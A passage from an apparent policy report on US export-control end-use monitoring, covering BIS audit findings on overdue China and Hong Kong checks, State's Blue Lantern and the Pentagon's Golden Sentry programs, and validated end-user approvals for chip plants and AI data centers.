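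The 23 missed visits involved goods worth a total of $1.75 million. The public version of the audit redacts what the goods were, but says they raised concerns about national security, weapons of mass destruction, military users or investigations. When the auditors pointed out the missed visits, BIS put internal notices in its case system so that the Chinese buyers would face extra scrutiny before receiving more US goods. These notices help with future orders but do not establish where the earlier goods went.

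In most of the remaining 76 verifications, the officer had made the trip but the specialist had then failed to rate the result and send it to the supervisor. The limits were five and ten days. Half of the 76 had been open for less than a year, 30 for one to two years, and eight for longer, including two for more than four years.

The delay slowed both paperwork and follow-up. In 13 of the 76 cases, specialists had not put Chinese parties with unfavorable or unverified results on the Watch List, and in five they had not opened an investigative lead. After the audit, BIS added the parties in the 13 cases to the Watch List, opened leads, or did both.

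BIS managers learned about the open and missed verifications from the auditors. One supervisor partly blamed the case system, which cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors have to open each record to see its status. But BIS approved at most 238 verifications a year for China and Hong Kong, fewer than five a week, so a supervisor could have tracked them in a spreadsheet.

### BIS's reply and the agreed remedies

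BIS disputed the auditors' conclusion that it "has not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong". It pointed out that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement, which also includes criminal and administrative cases. The auditors agreed but said that checks are the main way BIS verifies that exported goods have not been diverted. BIS's objection to the wording is fair, because an audit of post-shipment verifications cannot support a conclusion about all its enforcement. BIS did not dispute the facts about the 99 open checks.

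BIS also said that the present administration was fixing "the last administration's weaknesses". Most of the five years fell under President Biden, but the same office's March 2020 audit, published during President Trump's first term, had already found that some checks stayed open for years because no supervisor had given them a final rating.

BIS has accepted two remedies from the June audit. Supervisors will routinely follow each verification from approval to closure, confirming that the specialist has notified the officer, submitted the result on time and opened any necessary lead. They will also report the status of every approved verification and its follow-up to the assistant secretary for export enforcement. If they do this, a check can no longer stay open for four years without a senior official knowing.

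After the May audit, BIS also agreed that specialists should keep all supporting documents in one place and explain in writing why they have not carried out a recommended action. The second requirement would have made someone give a reason for ignoring the officer's advice about the Hong Kong company. Supervisors are to confirm that all follow-up is complete before they close a check.

It is less clear how BIS will build these safeguards into its software. In March 2026 it told the auditors that it would program the existing case system to help supervisors confirm follow-up. But according to the June audit, BIS has no plans to add automatic alerts to that system and intends to overhaul its information technology instead. Until the system is replaced, the safeguards depend largely on supervisors remembering to check that follow-up has happened.

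BIS had to give the auditors an action plan within 60 days of each audit, so the plans were due by early July and late August 2026. Neither plan appears to be public as of early December. The only corrections on record are the Watch List entries, leads and internal notices that BIS made while the auditors were asking about them.

### Reports to Congress

The Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report for fiscal 2025 does not break down the year's 1,840 checks by rating, so readers cannot tell how often officers found a problem. The bureau also reports 455 warning letters, 705 detentions of goods and 232 seizures for that year, but not how many of these began with a check.

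The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which President Trump signed on August 19, 2025, requires the Commerce Department to report every year to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The reports must give the date, location and result of end-use checks, along with details of license applications. The reports cover only companies that are on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users and are located in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The department must leave out anything that could jeopardize an ongoing investigation.

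Akin Gump's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) notes that the leaders of the relevant committees could already request this information. Under the law, they no longer have to. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025), one lawyer expected the reports to push BIS to make more end-use checks. He also expected BIS to take longer over the applications it has to report.

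The first report was due by August 19, 2026. The public may never see it, because the law keeps everything confidential except aggregate statistics on license applications. Congress can lift that kind of confidentiality. In November 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under export control law to publish information about applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The results of end-use checks are still confidential by default.

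The law would not have revealed most of the auditors' findings. It does not cover companies in Malaysia, because Malaysia is not under a US arms embargo, or Chinese companies that are on neither list. For the companies it does cover, BIS must report the result of each check but not what it did next, so the committees could learn that a check was unverified but not whether anyone had put the company on the Watch List.

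## Blue Lantern and other checks on arms exports

The State Department publishes more about its end-use checks than the Commerce Department does about its own. Each year it reports how many checks on commercial arms exports it began and closed under its Blue Lantern program, how many had unfavorable results, and why.

### What the program covers

Section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act requires the President to monitor what happens to American arms abroad. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) explains that the monitoring must provide "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that recipients follow US conditions on using, transferring and securing the arms. The executive branch does this through two programs. State's Blue Lantern covers commercial sales, in which a US company gets a license from State and sells directly to a foreign buyer. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers arms that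 the US government sells or gives to another government.

*End-use monitoring*, a section of the State Department's arms export regulations, makes all defense articles, technical data and services exported under the regulations subject to Blue Lantern. Defense articles are those on the US Munitions List, whose 21 categories include firearms, missiles, military electronics and spacecraft. The program does not cover dual-use goods such as AI servers, but it still covers the firearms that State did not hand over to Commerce in 2020. Of the 226 checks State closed in fiscal 2022, 36 involved firearms, and three of those had unfavorable results, according to the Washington Tariff and Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*.

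### How a case runs

Suppose a US manufacturer asks State for a license to sell 200 military night-vision goggles to a dealer in Lisbon, who says the Portuguese police have ordered them. State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls checks the names on the application against its internal Watch List, which is separate from the one BIS keeps. In fiscal 2025, State's list held about 295,000 entities, ranging from parties barred from receiving US arms to parties that need a closer look.

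A match rarely leads to a check. The directorate reviewed 173,514 matches that year and began checks on just over 390 authorizations or applications, fewer than one for every 400 matches, according to Sandler, Travis and Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. A case can also begin without a match, when an analyst notices a warning sign or another office refers the application. National Law Review's *Blue Lantern Report FY2020* lists unfamiliar foreign parties, sensitive technology and unusual shipping patterns as the main reasons for selecting a license for a check.

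The directorate then sends a cable to the US embassy in Lisbon with questions for the dealer and the police. According to a February 2023 GAO report, embassy officials make their inquiries by letter, and the directorate recommends that they also visit, particularly if the company is new. A visit can show how the dealer runs the business, who owns it, and how it stores and counts its stock. A Blue Lantern check may therefore involve no visit, whereas a visit is the main part of a BIS check.

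The embassy cables its findings to Washington, where the directorate closes the case as favorable or unfavorable. If the embassy could not finish for logistical reasons that do not reflect badly on the buyer, the directorate can close the case as "no action" instead. The consequences depend on when the check took place:

- Before the license. The embassy tries to confirm that the dealer is genuine and that the police ordered the goggles. After an unfavorable result, State can deny the application, return it without action or add conditions to the license.
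- After the license but before shipment. State makes these checks only occasionally, when new information casts doubt on a sale it has already approved. It can still suspend or revoke the license.
- After shipment. The embassy tries to confirm that the police have the goggles and use them as the license allows. If they do not, State can revoke the license for any further deliveries, update the Watch List, bring a civil case or refer the matter to law enforcement.

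In fiscal 2019 State added a check on foreign companies that another foreign firm has acquired. Staff review the company's management and security controls instead of a particular sale. State had made about 50 of these checks by fiscal 2021 and usually leaves them out of its totals.

State may soon have fewer license applications to screen. In December 2026, The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026) reported that the department was moving to exempt low-sensitivity defense items from case-by-case controls. If exporters no longer had to apply for licenses for these items, State would lose the chance to check buyers in advance and would have to rely on checks after shipment.

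### Results for fiscal 2025

The State Department began checks in 82 countries in fiscal 2025, up from 70 in fiscal 2024, when it began checks on 292 authorizations or applications. It closed more than 350 cases in 2025 and rated 27% unfavorable, down from 123 of 341, or 36%, in 2024, according to Sandler, Travis and Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. The unfavorable rates varied widely by region.

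| Region | Share of checks begun, 2025 | Unfavorable, 2024 | Unfavorable, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 37% | 36% | 23% |
| Western Hemisphere | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7% | 40% | 10% |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 5% | 55% | 33% |
| South and Central Asia | 4% | 17% | 50% |

Refusal to cooperate was the most common cause of an unfavorable result in 2025, accounting for 55 cases. In 29 cases, State found derogatory information about the foreign party or judged the party unreliable. It could not confirm the order or the receipt of the goods in 20 cases, could not confirm that the foreign party existed in nine, and found storage insecure in five.

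These causes add up to 118, but 27% of 350 cases is only about 95. State would have had to close about 437 cases for 118 to be 27% of them, so it must have recorded more than one cause for some cases. For example, a dealer who ignores the embassy's letters may also have a criminal record, and would then be counted under both causes. State did the same in fiscal 2021, when the causes added up to 106 for 77 unfavorable cases, according to figures in Sandler, Travis and Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find More Problems*.

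If State counted each refusal once, more than half of the unfavorable cases in 2025 involved a refusal, compared with about a quarter in 2024. Unfavorable cases without a refusal fell from 91 to about 40. The overall rate therefore fell even though refusals rose, because other unfavorable cases fell by much more.

### Why the rate does not measure diversion

An unfavorable result means that the embassy's findings did not match the license application or that State could not verify them. It does not necessarily mean that the buyer diverted anything. State rated 30% of closed cases unfavorable in both fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2022 but documented no potential or actual diversion in either year. It did find seven unauthorized reexports or retransfers over the two years, about 1.5% of the 482 cases closed. Those would count as diversion as BIS uses the term for dual-use goods, so State apparently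 defines it more narrowly.

The unfavorable rate has also moved up and down without any clear trend.

| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Cases closed | Unfavorable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 187 | 181 | 101 | 56% |
| 2020 | 272 | 181 | 43 | 24% |
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 77 | 30% |
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 67 | 30% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 123 | 36% |
| 2025 | over 390 | over 350 | about 95 | 27% |

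The table has no figures for 2023, and those for 2019 are doubtful. Sandler, Travis and Rosenberg's *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems* gives the 101 cases out of 181, which is 56 percent, but its opening sentence puts the share at "more than 40 percent". State also changed its counting method in 2019, from counting every application that a check might affect to counting only those with a direct bearing on the check. Comparisons with earlier years, when it reported several hundred checks annually, are therefore unreliable.

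State chooses cases by risk, so the share of unfavorable results can change even when buyers' behavior does not. Suppose it checks 200 suspicious-looking buyers and 100 ordinary-looking ones, and 40% of the first group and 10% of the second get unfavorable results. That is 90 of 300 cases, or 30%. If the next year it again checks 200 suspicious-looking buyers but 200 ordinary-looking ones, and the rate within each group stays the same, the total is 100 of 400, or 25%. State began about a third more checks in 2025 than in 2024, so a similar change in the mix of cases may have affected the overall rate, but the published figures do not show how risky the added cases were.

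Regional rates have the same weakness, and some are based on very few checks. South and Central Asia accounted for 4% of the checks begun in 2025, or about 16. The region's unfavorable rate was 44% in 2020, 30% in 2021, 17% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. With so few checks, a handful of bad results can cause swings that large. A region's rate may also be high because analysts there check only the worst-looking buyers, or low because they check widely.

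The regional figures cannot be combined exactly, because State closes many cases in a different year from the one in which it began them. The 2025 rates and each region's share of the checks begun therefore cover different groups of cases. Weighting the rates by those shares gives an average of about 23%, not 27%.

### Blue Lantern and BIS checks compared

| | Blue Lantern | BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, fiscal 2025 | Over 390 checks begun | 1,840 checks completed |
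| Who checks | Embassy staff, by letter or visit | Mostly export control officers, by visit |
| Timing | Before the license, before shipment or after shipment | 97% after shipment |
| Selection | Watch List matches, warning signs and referrals | Searches of shipping and license records, and intelligence |
| Adverse results | 27% unfavorable in fiscal 2025 | 6% unfavorable and 14% unverified in the Russia and Belarus checks |
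| Published detail | Results by region, causes and types of action taken | Totals, without ratings |

BIS makes many more checks than State, but it also oversees far more trade. In fiscal 2021, State began Blue Lantern checks on 281 of 19,125 authorizations and requests, or about 1 in 68. BIS made a pre-license check for about 1 in 345 license applications that year. This comparison somewhat favors State, because its 281 checks include checks after shipment. Coverage after shipment cannot be compared fairly, because one State license can cover many deliveries and most of the goods BIS oversees ship without a license.

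The 27% and the 6% are not comparable either. If a buyer refuses to cooperate, State rates the check unfavorable, while BIS would normally rate it unverified. The closest BIS figure is therefore the combined rate of almost 20%, but that rate covers only checks related to two countries.

State's approach has an enforcement advantage because a buyer gains nothing by ignoring the embassy. BIS's separate category is fairer to companies whose governments block a visit, though State can use its "no action" outcome when the buyer is not at fault.

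State's reports show that refusals rose in 2025, while nobody outside the government could learn this about BIS checks. But the reports contain little about individual cases. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Obtains Data on Arms Export End-use Monitoring*, they gave detailed summaries of only a few unfavorable cases. The federation obtained a government document that listed the country and type of goods for each unfavorable case, including seven involving Bolivia among the 83 closed in fiscal 2004. The causes ranged from minor breaches of an agreement to gray-market sales to embargoed regimes, but all count equally in a single unfavorable rate.

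### Golden Sentry and sales between governments

When the Pentagon sells arms to another government, the buyer must let US representatives inspect the arms and verify how it secures and uses them. The standard terms of every sale include this duty, according to the Defense Security Cooperation University, which trains the officials involved. The representatives are usually military staff at the US embassy, in what the Pentagon calls a security cooperation organization.

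For most arms, these staff make routine checks at least once a quarter while doing other work. On one visit that GAO's auditors joined, officials saw US-supplied helicopters undergoing maintenance at a base and afterwards filled in a monitoring report. In another country, an official noticed vehicle markings suggesting that the army had passed the vehicles to a unit the United States had not authorized.

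More sensitive items receive enhanced monitoring, which means a yearly security inspection of the storage site and an inventory by serial number. The program covers night-vision devices, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, drones and secure communications equipment, among other items, according to National Law Review's *Golden Sentry Program Report FY2020*. An inventory is more demanding than the random sampling an officer might do in a data center, because the staff try to account for every item. One such check revealed that some night-vision devices were missing. An official who inspected missiles told GAO that he always looked at the seals on their containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken.

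The inventories are much better for establishing where the weapons are than how the buyer uses them. GAO found in 2022 that the monitoring was not designed to detect use for unauthorized purposes.

Access can be a problem even when the buyer has agreed to it. Several security cooperation offices told GAO that fighting or host-country restrictions had kept them from storage sites. In 2022 the Pentagon began to let partners in hostile environments count the items themselves and report the results. In Ukraine, early reviews by the Pentagon's watchdog found gaps in the tracking of sensitive items, but later reviews found marked improvement after the United States expanded its monitoring, according to The Intercept's *The State Department Isn't Telling Congress* (2025). The war also led State to suspend routine Blue Lantern checks in Ukraine in 2022. It verified sales by consulting the Ukrainian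 embassy in Washington, then resumed a limited number of visits the next year.

### What happened to 158 incidents

Golden Sentry staff have to report possible violations to State, which investigates them and decides whether to tell Congress. In September 2025, GAO reported that the Pentagon's tracking system held 158 incidents as of February, most of them reported to State since 2019. Over the same period, State had reported three violations to Congress.

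The incidents range from poor storage to weapons in enemy hands, and some turned out not to be violations, so the gap does not mean that State hid 155 violations. The more serious finding is that State could not show how it had decided which ones to report. Its officials had no formal procedure for judging whether an incident met the legal test for reporting, and they kept written decisions only for the three they had reported. They searched their email for information on the others.

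GAO examined 12 incidents closely, and State could document findings or actions for only two. In one of the 158 incidents, an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile. The tracking system listed the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the responsible State official told GAO he had not investigated it. In another, someone had reported in 2020 that a terrorist organization had received a US military vehicle. Five years later the case was still open, and the responsible official did not remember it.

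State also applied a stricter test than the law sets. The Arms Export Control Act requires it to report promptly when it receives information that a substantial violation "may have occurred". Officials told GAO that they typically did not consider reporting until they had confirmed a violation. In one of the three cases that State did report, which involved vehicles operated by a hostile armed group, State took 30 weeks to make the determination and inform Congress.

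Monitoring had little visible effect on new sales. US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries in GAO's sample while the incidents were under investigation. Some of these sales may have been justified, since an incident can be minor and a close ally may need weapons urgently. But embassy staff are supposed to judge whether a buyer can safeguard American technology, and they could not consider past incidents if State had not recorded its findings. State agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including setting deadlines for investigations and documenting their results.

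GAO's review covered transfers between governments, so it provides no evidence about how State follows up Blue Lantern cases. But the lapses GAO found resemble those the Commerce Department's inspector general found in BIS's follow-up.

A White House order of February 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to develop clear criteria for which weapons need enhanced monitoring. It also directed State, the Pentagon and Commerce to coordinate their end-use monitoring. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* concludes that the order's instructions on such controls mostly imply lighter regulation. Clearer criteria could therefore shorten the list of weapons that staff must count every year.

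### What could carry over to dual-use goods

BIS could copy State's reporting with little extra work. It already rates every check, so it could publish the ratings by region and cause without naming companies. Publishing its reasons for selecting buyers would be even more useful, because readers could then tell whether a change in the rate came from the buyers themselves or from how BIS selected them.

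BIS could also adopt State's checks on acquired companies. A review triggered by a change of ownership might help in a case like Megaspeed's, where it is unclear who controls the company, but only if BIS learned of the change and the company disclosed its real owners.

State has shared its Blue Lantern Watch List with BIS since fiscal 2020. This helps BIS, but probably only modestly with AI servers, because the list grew out of the arms trade and a new server reseller may never have bought weapons.

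Golden Sentry's inventories would suit AI servers better than most dual-use goods. Like missiles, servers are expensive, carry serial numbers and stay in a few buildings. At three minutes per server, an officer could check a hall of 500 in 25 hours, once a year, and would notice if even one were missing. This method would not work for cheap microchips that a factory solders into thousands of products. Seals would be of little use on running servers, because technicians have to open them for repairs, but could protect stored servers between visits.

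The right to inspect is harder to carry over from arms sales to dual-use exports. A government that buys American missiles can promise access to its own bases. A private data center can agree, as a condition of its license, to admit an officer, but it cannot promise that its government will let the officer into the country. The buyer of a missile system also needs American spare parts and training for decades, while a company that has received its servers may need nothing more from the United States.

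That long relationship can also discourage enforcement. A Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff might not tell State about badly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country. BIS officers checking an ordinary company have less reason to hold back, but they could have similar concerns about reporting problems at a data center backed by a friendly government.

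## Approving trusted end users in advance

Since June 2007, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has offered some foreign companies advance approval as validated end users (VEUs). To be approved, a company must accept vetting and agree to keep records for BIS and allow on-site reviews. In return, its suppliers can ship it listed items without applying for a license each time.

A chip factory that needs different parts every week cannot easily wait two months for each license, and BIS learns little from reviewing repeated applications for the same sort of equipment. Approving the factory once saves work for both and lets BIS concentrate on the site.

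### The application and the conditions

The company can apply for itself, or an exporter can apply on its behalf. BIS's *Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization* lists the required information, including the company's owners, its joint ventures, its dealings with governments and armed forces, the items it wants and the address where it will use them. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a letter agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials.

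The End-User Review Committee decides whether to approve a company. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and the State, Defense and Energy departments are members. The committee considers the company's record of using goods properly, its compliance with US export controls, its relationships with other companies, and how well the host country controls its own exports. It also considers whether officials should visit the company before approving it.

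Approving a company takes a unanimous vote, while removing one takes only a majority. Like the voting rules for the Entity List, this makes it easier to restrict trade than to allow it. A company that is denied approval can still buy under ordinary licenses.

The approval letter names the items and sets any conditions. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the section of the Export Administration Regulations on the program, requires the supplier to obtain a certification from the company before the first shipment and to tell the company in writing what it is shipping under the program. The company can use the goods only at its own site or one it effectively controls, and needs separate permission to reexport them.

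The company must also promptly report any material change to the information it gave BIS, whereas an ordinary license lets some changes go unreported. If a validated end user breaks the conditions, BIS can suspend or revoke its status, entirely or for some items.

### China, India and GAO's warning

The original program, now called the general authorization, covers only China and India. Approved companies in China may use the goods only for civil purposes, while those in India may also use them for military purposes. Neither group may receive items that the United States controls because of their use in missiles or crime control.

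BIS approved its first five companies in China in October 2007, including Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. In December 2020, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, citing evidence of its dealings with China's military industry. The 2007 approval may have been reasonable given what BIS knew at the time, but an approval with no fixed end date needs new evidence over time.

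GAO warned in September 2008 that the Commerce Department might be unable to ensure that approved Chinese sites used American equipment as intended. The program relied on on-site reviews, but the United States had no agreement with China specifically covering them. The two governments' 2004 understanding on end-use visits predated the program by three years. China's Ministry of Commerce could therefore prevent a review even after a factory had signed the letter agreeing to it.

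This problem is more serious for the VEU program than for ordinary licenses. BIS examines a sale before licensing it, but under the VEU program it gives up that examination in exchange for access to the site. If it can't get access, it has neither check.

### Removing the foreign-owned chip plants

By 2025, foreign chipmakers held some of the most valuable approvals in China. Samsung had a memory-chip plant in Xi'an, and SK hynix had others in Wuxi and Dalian. The United States had restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, but the EAR exempted certain validated end users from some of those restrictions, so these plants could keep receiving American tools that other factories in China could not get without a license.

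BIS removed some companies from the program in December 2024. In September 2025 it published *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, which removed the Samsung, SK hynix and Dalian plants. The change took effect at the end of the year, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, said its plant in Nanjing would lose its status at the same time.

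BIS described the approvals as a loophole that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage, because foreign-owned plants could import equipment without a license and American-owned ones could not. It did not base the decision on diversion. It said it intended to grant licenses for what the plants needed to keep operating, but not for expanding their capacity or upgrading their technology.

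In public, the companies mainly said they wanted to keep production running. SK hynix said it would stay in close contact with the South Korean and US governments to limit the effect on its business. In late December, Reuters reported that the United States had approved annual licenses for Samsung and SK hynix to bring chipmaking tools into their Chinese plants in 2026. TSMC received an annual license for its Nanjing plant and said the license would allow production to continue without interruption.

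An annual license gives BIS a fixed date to review again what a plant is importing. It gives the plant's owner, who plans equipment purchases years ahead, less certainty than open-ended approval. It also changes the incentive to cooperate, because a company will accept inspections more readily if it expects good conduct to protect its status, and these plants lost theirs for a reason unrelated to their conduct.

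The episode also suggests that BIS would hesitate to cut off a large site completely. It withdrew the approvals but promptly replaced them with licenses, because stopping the plants would have disrupted the supply of memory chips and harmed companies from a close ally.

### The data center version of October 2024

BIS extended the program to data centers in October 2024. Operators could apply for data centers in places where exports of advanced AI chips needed a license, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China. At the time, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) qualified, but Malaysia did not because most buyers there could get the chips without a license.

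An approved data center could receive almost any licensed item it needed, including AI servers and network equipment, except military items and goods barred from the whole program. It could move what it received only between its own approved sites in the same country.

The application asked for much more than the original one. According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), operators had to provide:

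- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented them from disclosing it;
- any dealings with organizations on US blacklists;
- a description of physical security, cybersecurity and the rules on who could enter the site or log in;
- a plan showing how much computing power each intended use required;
- an account of the network, its suppliers and the company's export control training.

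BIS could then tailor the conditions to the risk. Its examples included barring people who worked for companies on the Entity List, admitting US inspectors as necessary, and not providing computing power above a set amount to countries or organizations of concern.

The last of these conditions let BIS use an approval letter to restrict rentals of computing power that the general rules allowed. BIS had held since January 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Without that condition, a data center in Abu Dhabi could rent its servers to a Chinese company that could not have bought them.

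The 2024 rule also partly addressed GAO's warning. An applicant's national government would need to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely. *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), BIS's announcement of the program, said only that approval might involve such assurances. A promise of safe use is not necessarily a promise to admit inspectors. To solve the problem GAO identified, the assurances would have to cover entry to the country and the time allowed for arranging a visit.

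### Records for the inspector

Before a visit, the data center program would have given an officer a list of what should be in the building. The first two columns of the table follow from the 2024 rule, and the last column is an inference about how an officer could use each record.

| Record | Who supplies it | How an officer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Current inventory of items received | Data center, twice a year | Draw a sample of servers to inspect |
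| When each item arrived and who received it | Data center, twice a year | Match deliveries with the air waybills |
| What each shipment or group of shipments contained | Exporter, in a notice to the data center | Look for deliveries missing from the inventory |
| Quantity, value and destination of goods sent from a third country | The company that sent them, twice a year | Find deliveries that US export filings may not show |
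| How the data center is using its computing power | Data center, twice a year | Compare actual use with the plan in the application |
| Current customers and what they use | Data center, twice a year | Choose which contracts and bills to read |

The records are most useful when they come from different companies. If exporters' notices add up to 500 servers and the data center reports 450, BIS knows something is wrong before anyone visits the site. To hide the missing 50, a company would have to explain them away or persuade its suppliers to falsify their records.

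However, the reporting rule does not mention serial numbers. An officer who counts 500 servers in a hall whose inventory lists 500 cannot tell from the total whether they are the same servers. BIS could have required serial numbers in the approval letter, and it would have had good reason to do so for AI servers.

The customer list helps an officer find out how the buyer uses the goods, which is the hardest question in an end-use check. An officer could pick a customer that uses a tenth of the data center's computing power, ask for its contract and compare the bills with the system logs. If the customer is a shell company, the records may not reveal who is behind it, but they give the officer a name to investigate.

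### Universal and national approval

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license for advanced AI chips almost worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small quantities. The rule divided data center approvals into two categories.

A universal validated end user (VEU) would have been a company headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. One approval would have let it build data centers around the world, except in countries under a US arms embargo. A national VEU could have been headquartered anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but its approval would have covered only specified locations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

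BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, which the rule added to the EAR, limited where universal VEUs could place their AI chips. A company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the listed allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

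An American company with 100,000 identical AI chips would have had to keep 50,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 25,000 in countries outside the allied group, with no more than 7,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia. To use the full 25,000, it would have needed data centers in at least four of those countries.

Officers in Malaysia could not have verified compliance with the 7% limit by themselves, because the percentage depended on how many chips the company had worldwide. A company with 8,000 chips in Malaysia and 100,000 worldwide would have exceeded the limit, with 8% of its chips in Malaysia. If it had falsely claimed to own 115,000 chips in total, the share would have appeared to be just under 7%, even though its Malaysian inventory was accurate. BIS would have had to check the company's accounts for every country to detect the false total.

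The guidelines required a chip count for each facility every February and August, including chips that had broken, moved or been sold. A universal validated end user (VEU) had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Either kind of VEU had to report theft, loss or tampering in transit within 30 days and keep its records for five years.

The security requirements were also more specific than those of October 2024. Server rooms could not have windows. Each data center needed either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify its cybersecurity every year. Companies had to vet staff for past work with Chinese government bodies, among others. The baseline security duties were due to begin on January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce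 expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

One duty of National VEUs that did not depend on visits was to explain how they could verify that the chips had not left the approved country. BIS gave the example of measuring how long signals took to travel to nearby secure servers.

Companies from outside the allied group also needed an arrangement between their government and the United States. BIS could revoke a company's status if either government ended the arrangement. This gave companies a reason to press their governments to cooperate, much as BIS's 2022 policy on blocked end-use checks had done in China.

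### What is in force now

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. But the text stayed in the EAR for another 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was not to comply.

BIS sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In May, BIS reminded exporters that the rules from before January 2025 were still in effect. On that basis, a data center could have applied for approval under the October 2024 terms, although the printed regulations still contained the later terms.

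The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, which ended the universal and national categories. It is less clear whether the data center program of October 2024 survives. BIS said it was rescinding the changes that the AI Diffusion Rule had made, which would leave the program in place. But *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that BIS removed the whole data center framework. The general authorization for China and India appears unaffected.

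No data center appears ever to have received approval. BIS had said it would publish the name and location of each approved data center in the EAR, so an approval should have been easy to notice.

If BIS has dropped the data center program, it did so just as the November rule's new license requirement made the program relevant to Malaysia. The data center in Johor would have had no use for the program in October 2024, but it could now avoid a series of license applications by joining.

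The November rule's exemption for US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries also grants trust in advance, but it depends on a company's nationality, whereas the VEU program depended on what BIS had learned about the company and its site. Suppliers to the exempt companies must file the required reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and Gayed gives December 1 as the start of the first monthly cycle.

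BIS has also turned one of its possible VEU conditions into a general requirement. Companies now need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know the center will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. BIS defines "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed and precision, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the 500 servers in Johor held 4,000 H100s, the company could rent out just under a fifth of them to Chinese customers before reaching the threshold. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, do not trigger the requirement.

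Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. To enforce this, BIS will need to know who a data center's customers are and how much they use. Validated data centers would have given BIS that information twice a year.

### Checking a few sites thoroughly

The best argument for advance approval is that it lets a small staff cover a large amount of computing power. If BIS approved 40 large data centers and visited each twice a year, it would make 80 visits, equal to about 4% of the checks it completed in fiscal 2025. By contrast, a smuggler whose shipments face only ordinary targeting has a good chance of never receiving a visit.

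The visits would also be more productive. Officers could compare a site with its last inventory and see what had changed, instead of starting with an unfamiliar company and a few shipping papers. BIS would already have settled the terms of access while the company was still seeking approval and had a reason to agree.

The rules provided for periodic reviews of records and let BIS inspect a site on request, but they did not set a minimum number of visits. If BIS made no requests, it would be relying on the company's own reports. A missing report could also go unnoticed, as overdue checks in China and Hong Kong did, unless someone was assigned to look for it.

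Even accurate reports would soon have been out of date. Under the 2024 rule, a data center's January report covered the second half of the previous year. A company that sold 50 servers on July 2 would not have had to show the sale in an inventory until January 15, more than six months later. Companies also had to report material changes promptly, but one that had sold servers illegally would have been unlikely to comply.

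The threat of revocation is strongest while a company expects to keep buying. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so losing approval would hurt a data center operator that wants to stay competitive. It would do little harm to a company set up to obtain one large consignment, and it would not bring the chips back. Vetting has to keep such companies out, because the conditions that apply after approval will not restrain them.

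Advance approval suits established operators with many sites and a long-term need for American chips. It works poorly for new resellers, which are a more likely route for diversion. BIS would still need to run ordinary checks on new resellers, and its officers could spend more time on those checks if the large operators supplied good records.

### The Emirati and Saudi agreements

The largest recent chip deals in the Gulf depend on separate approvals. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized sales to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The department made both approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but did not specify them in its announcement.

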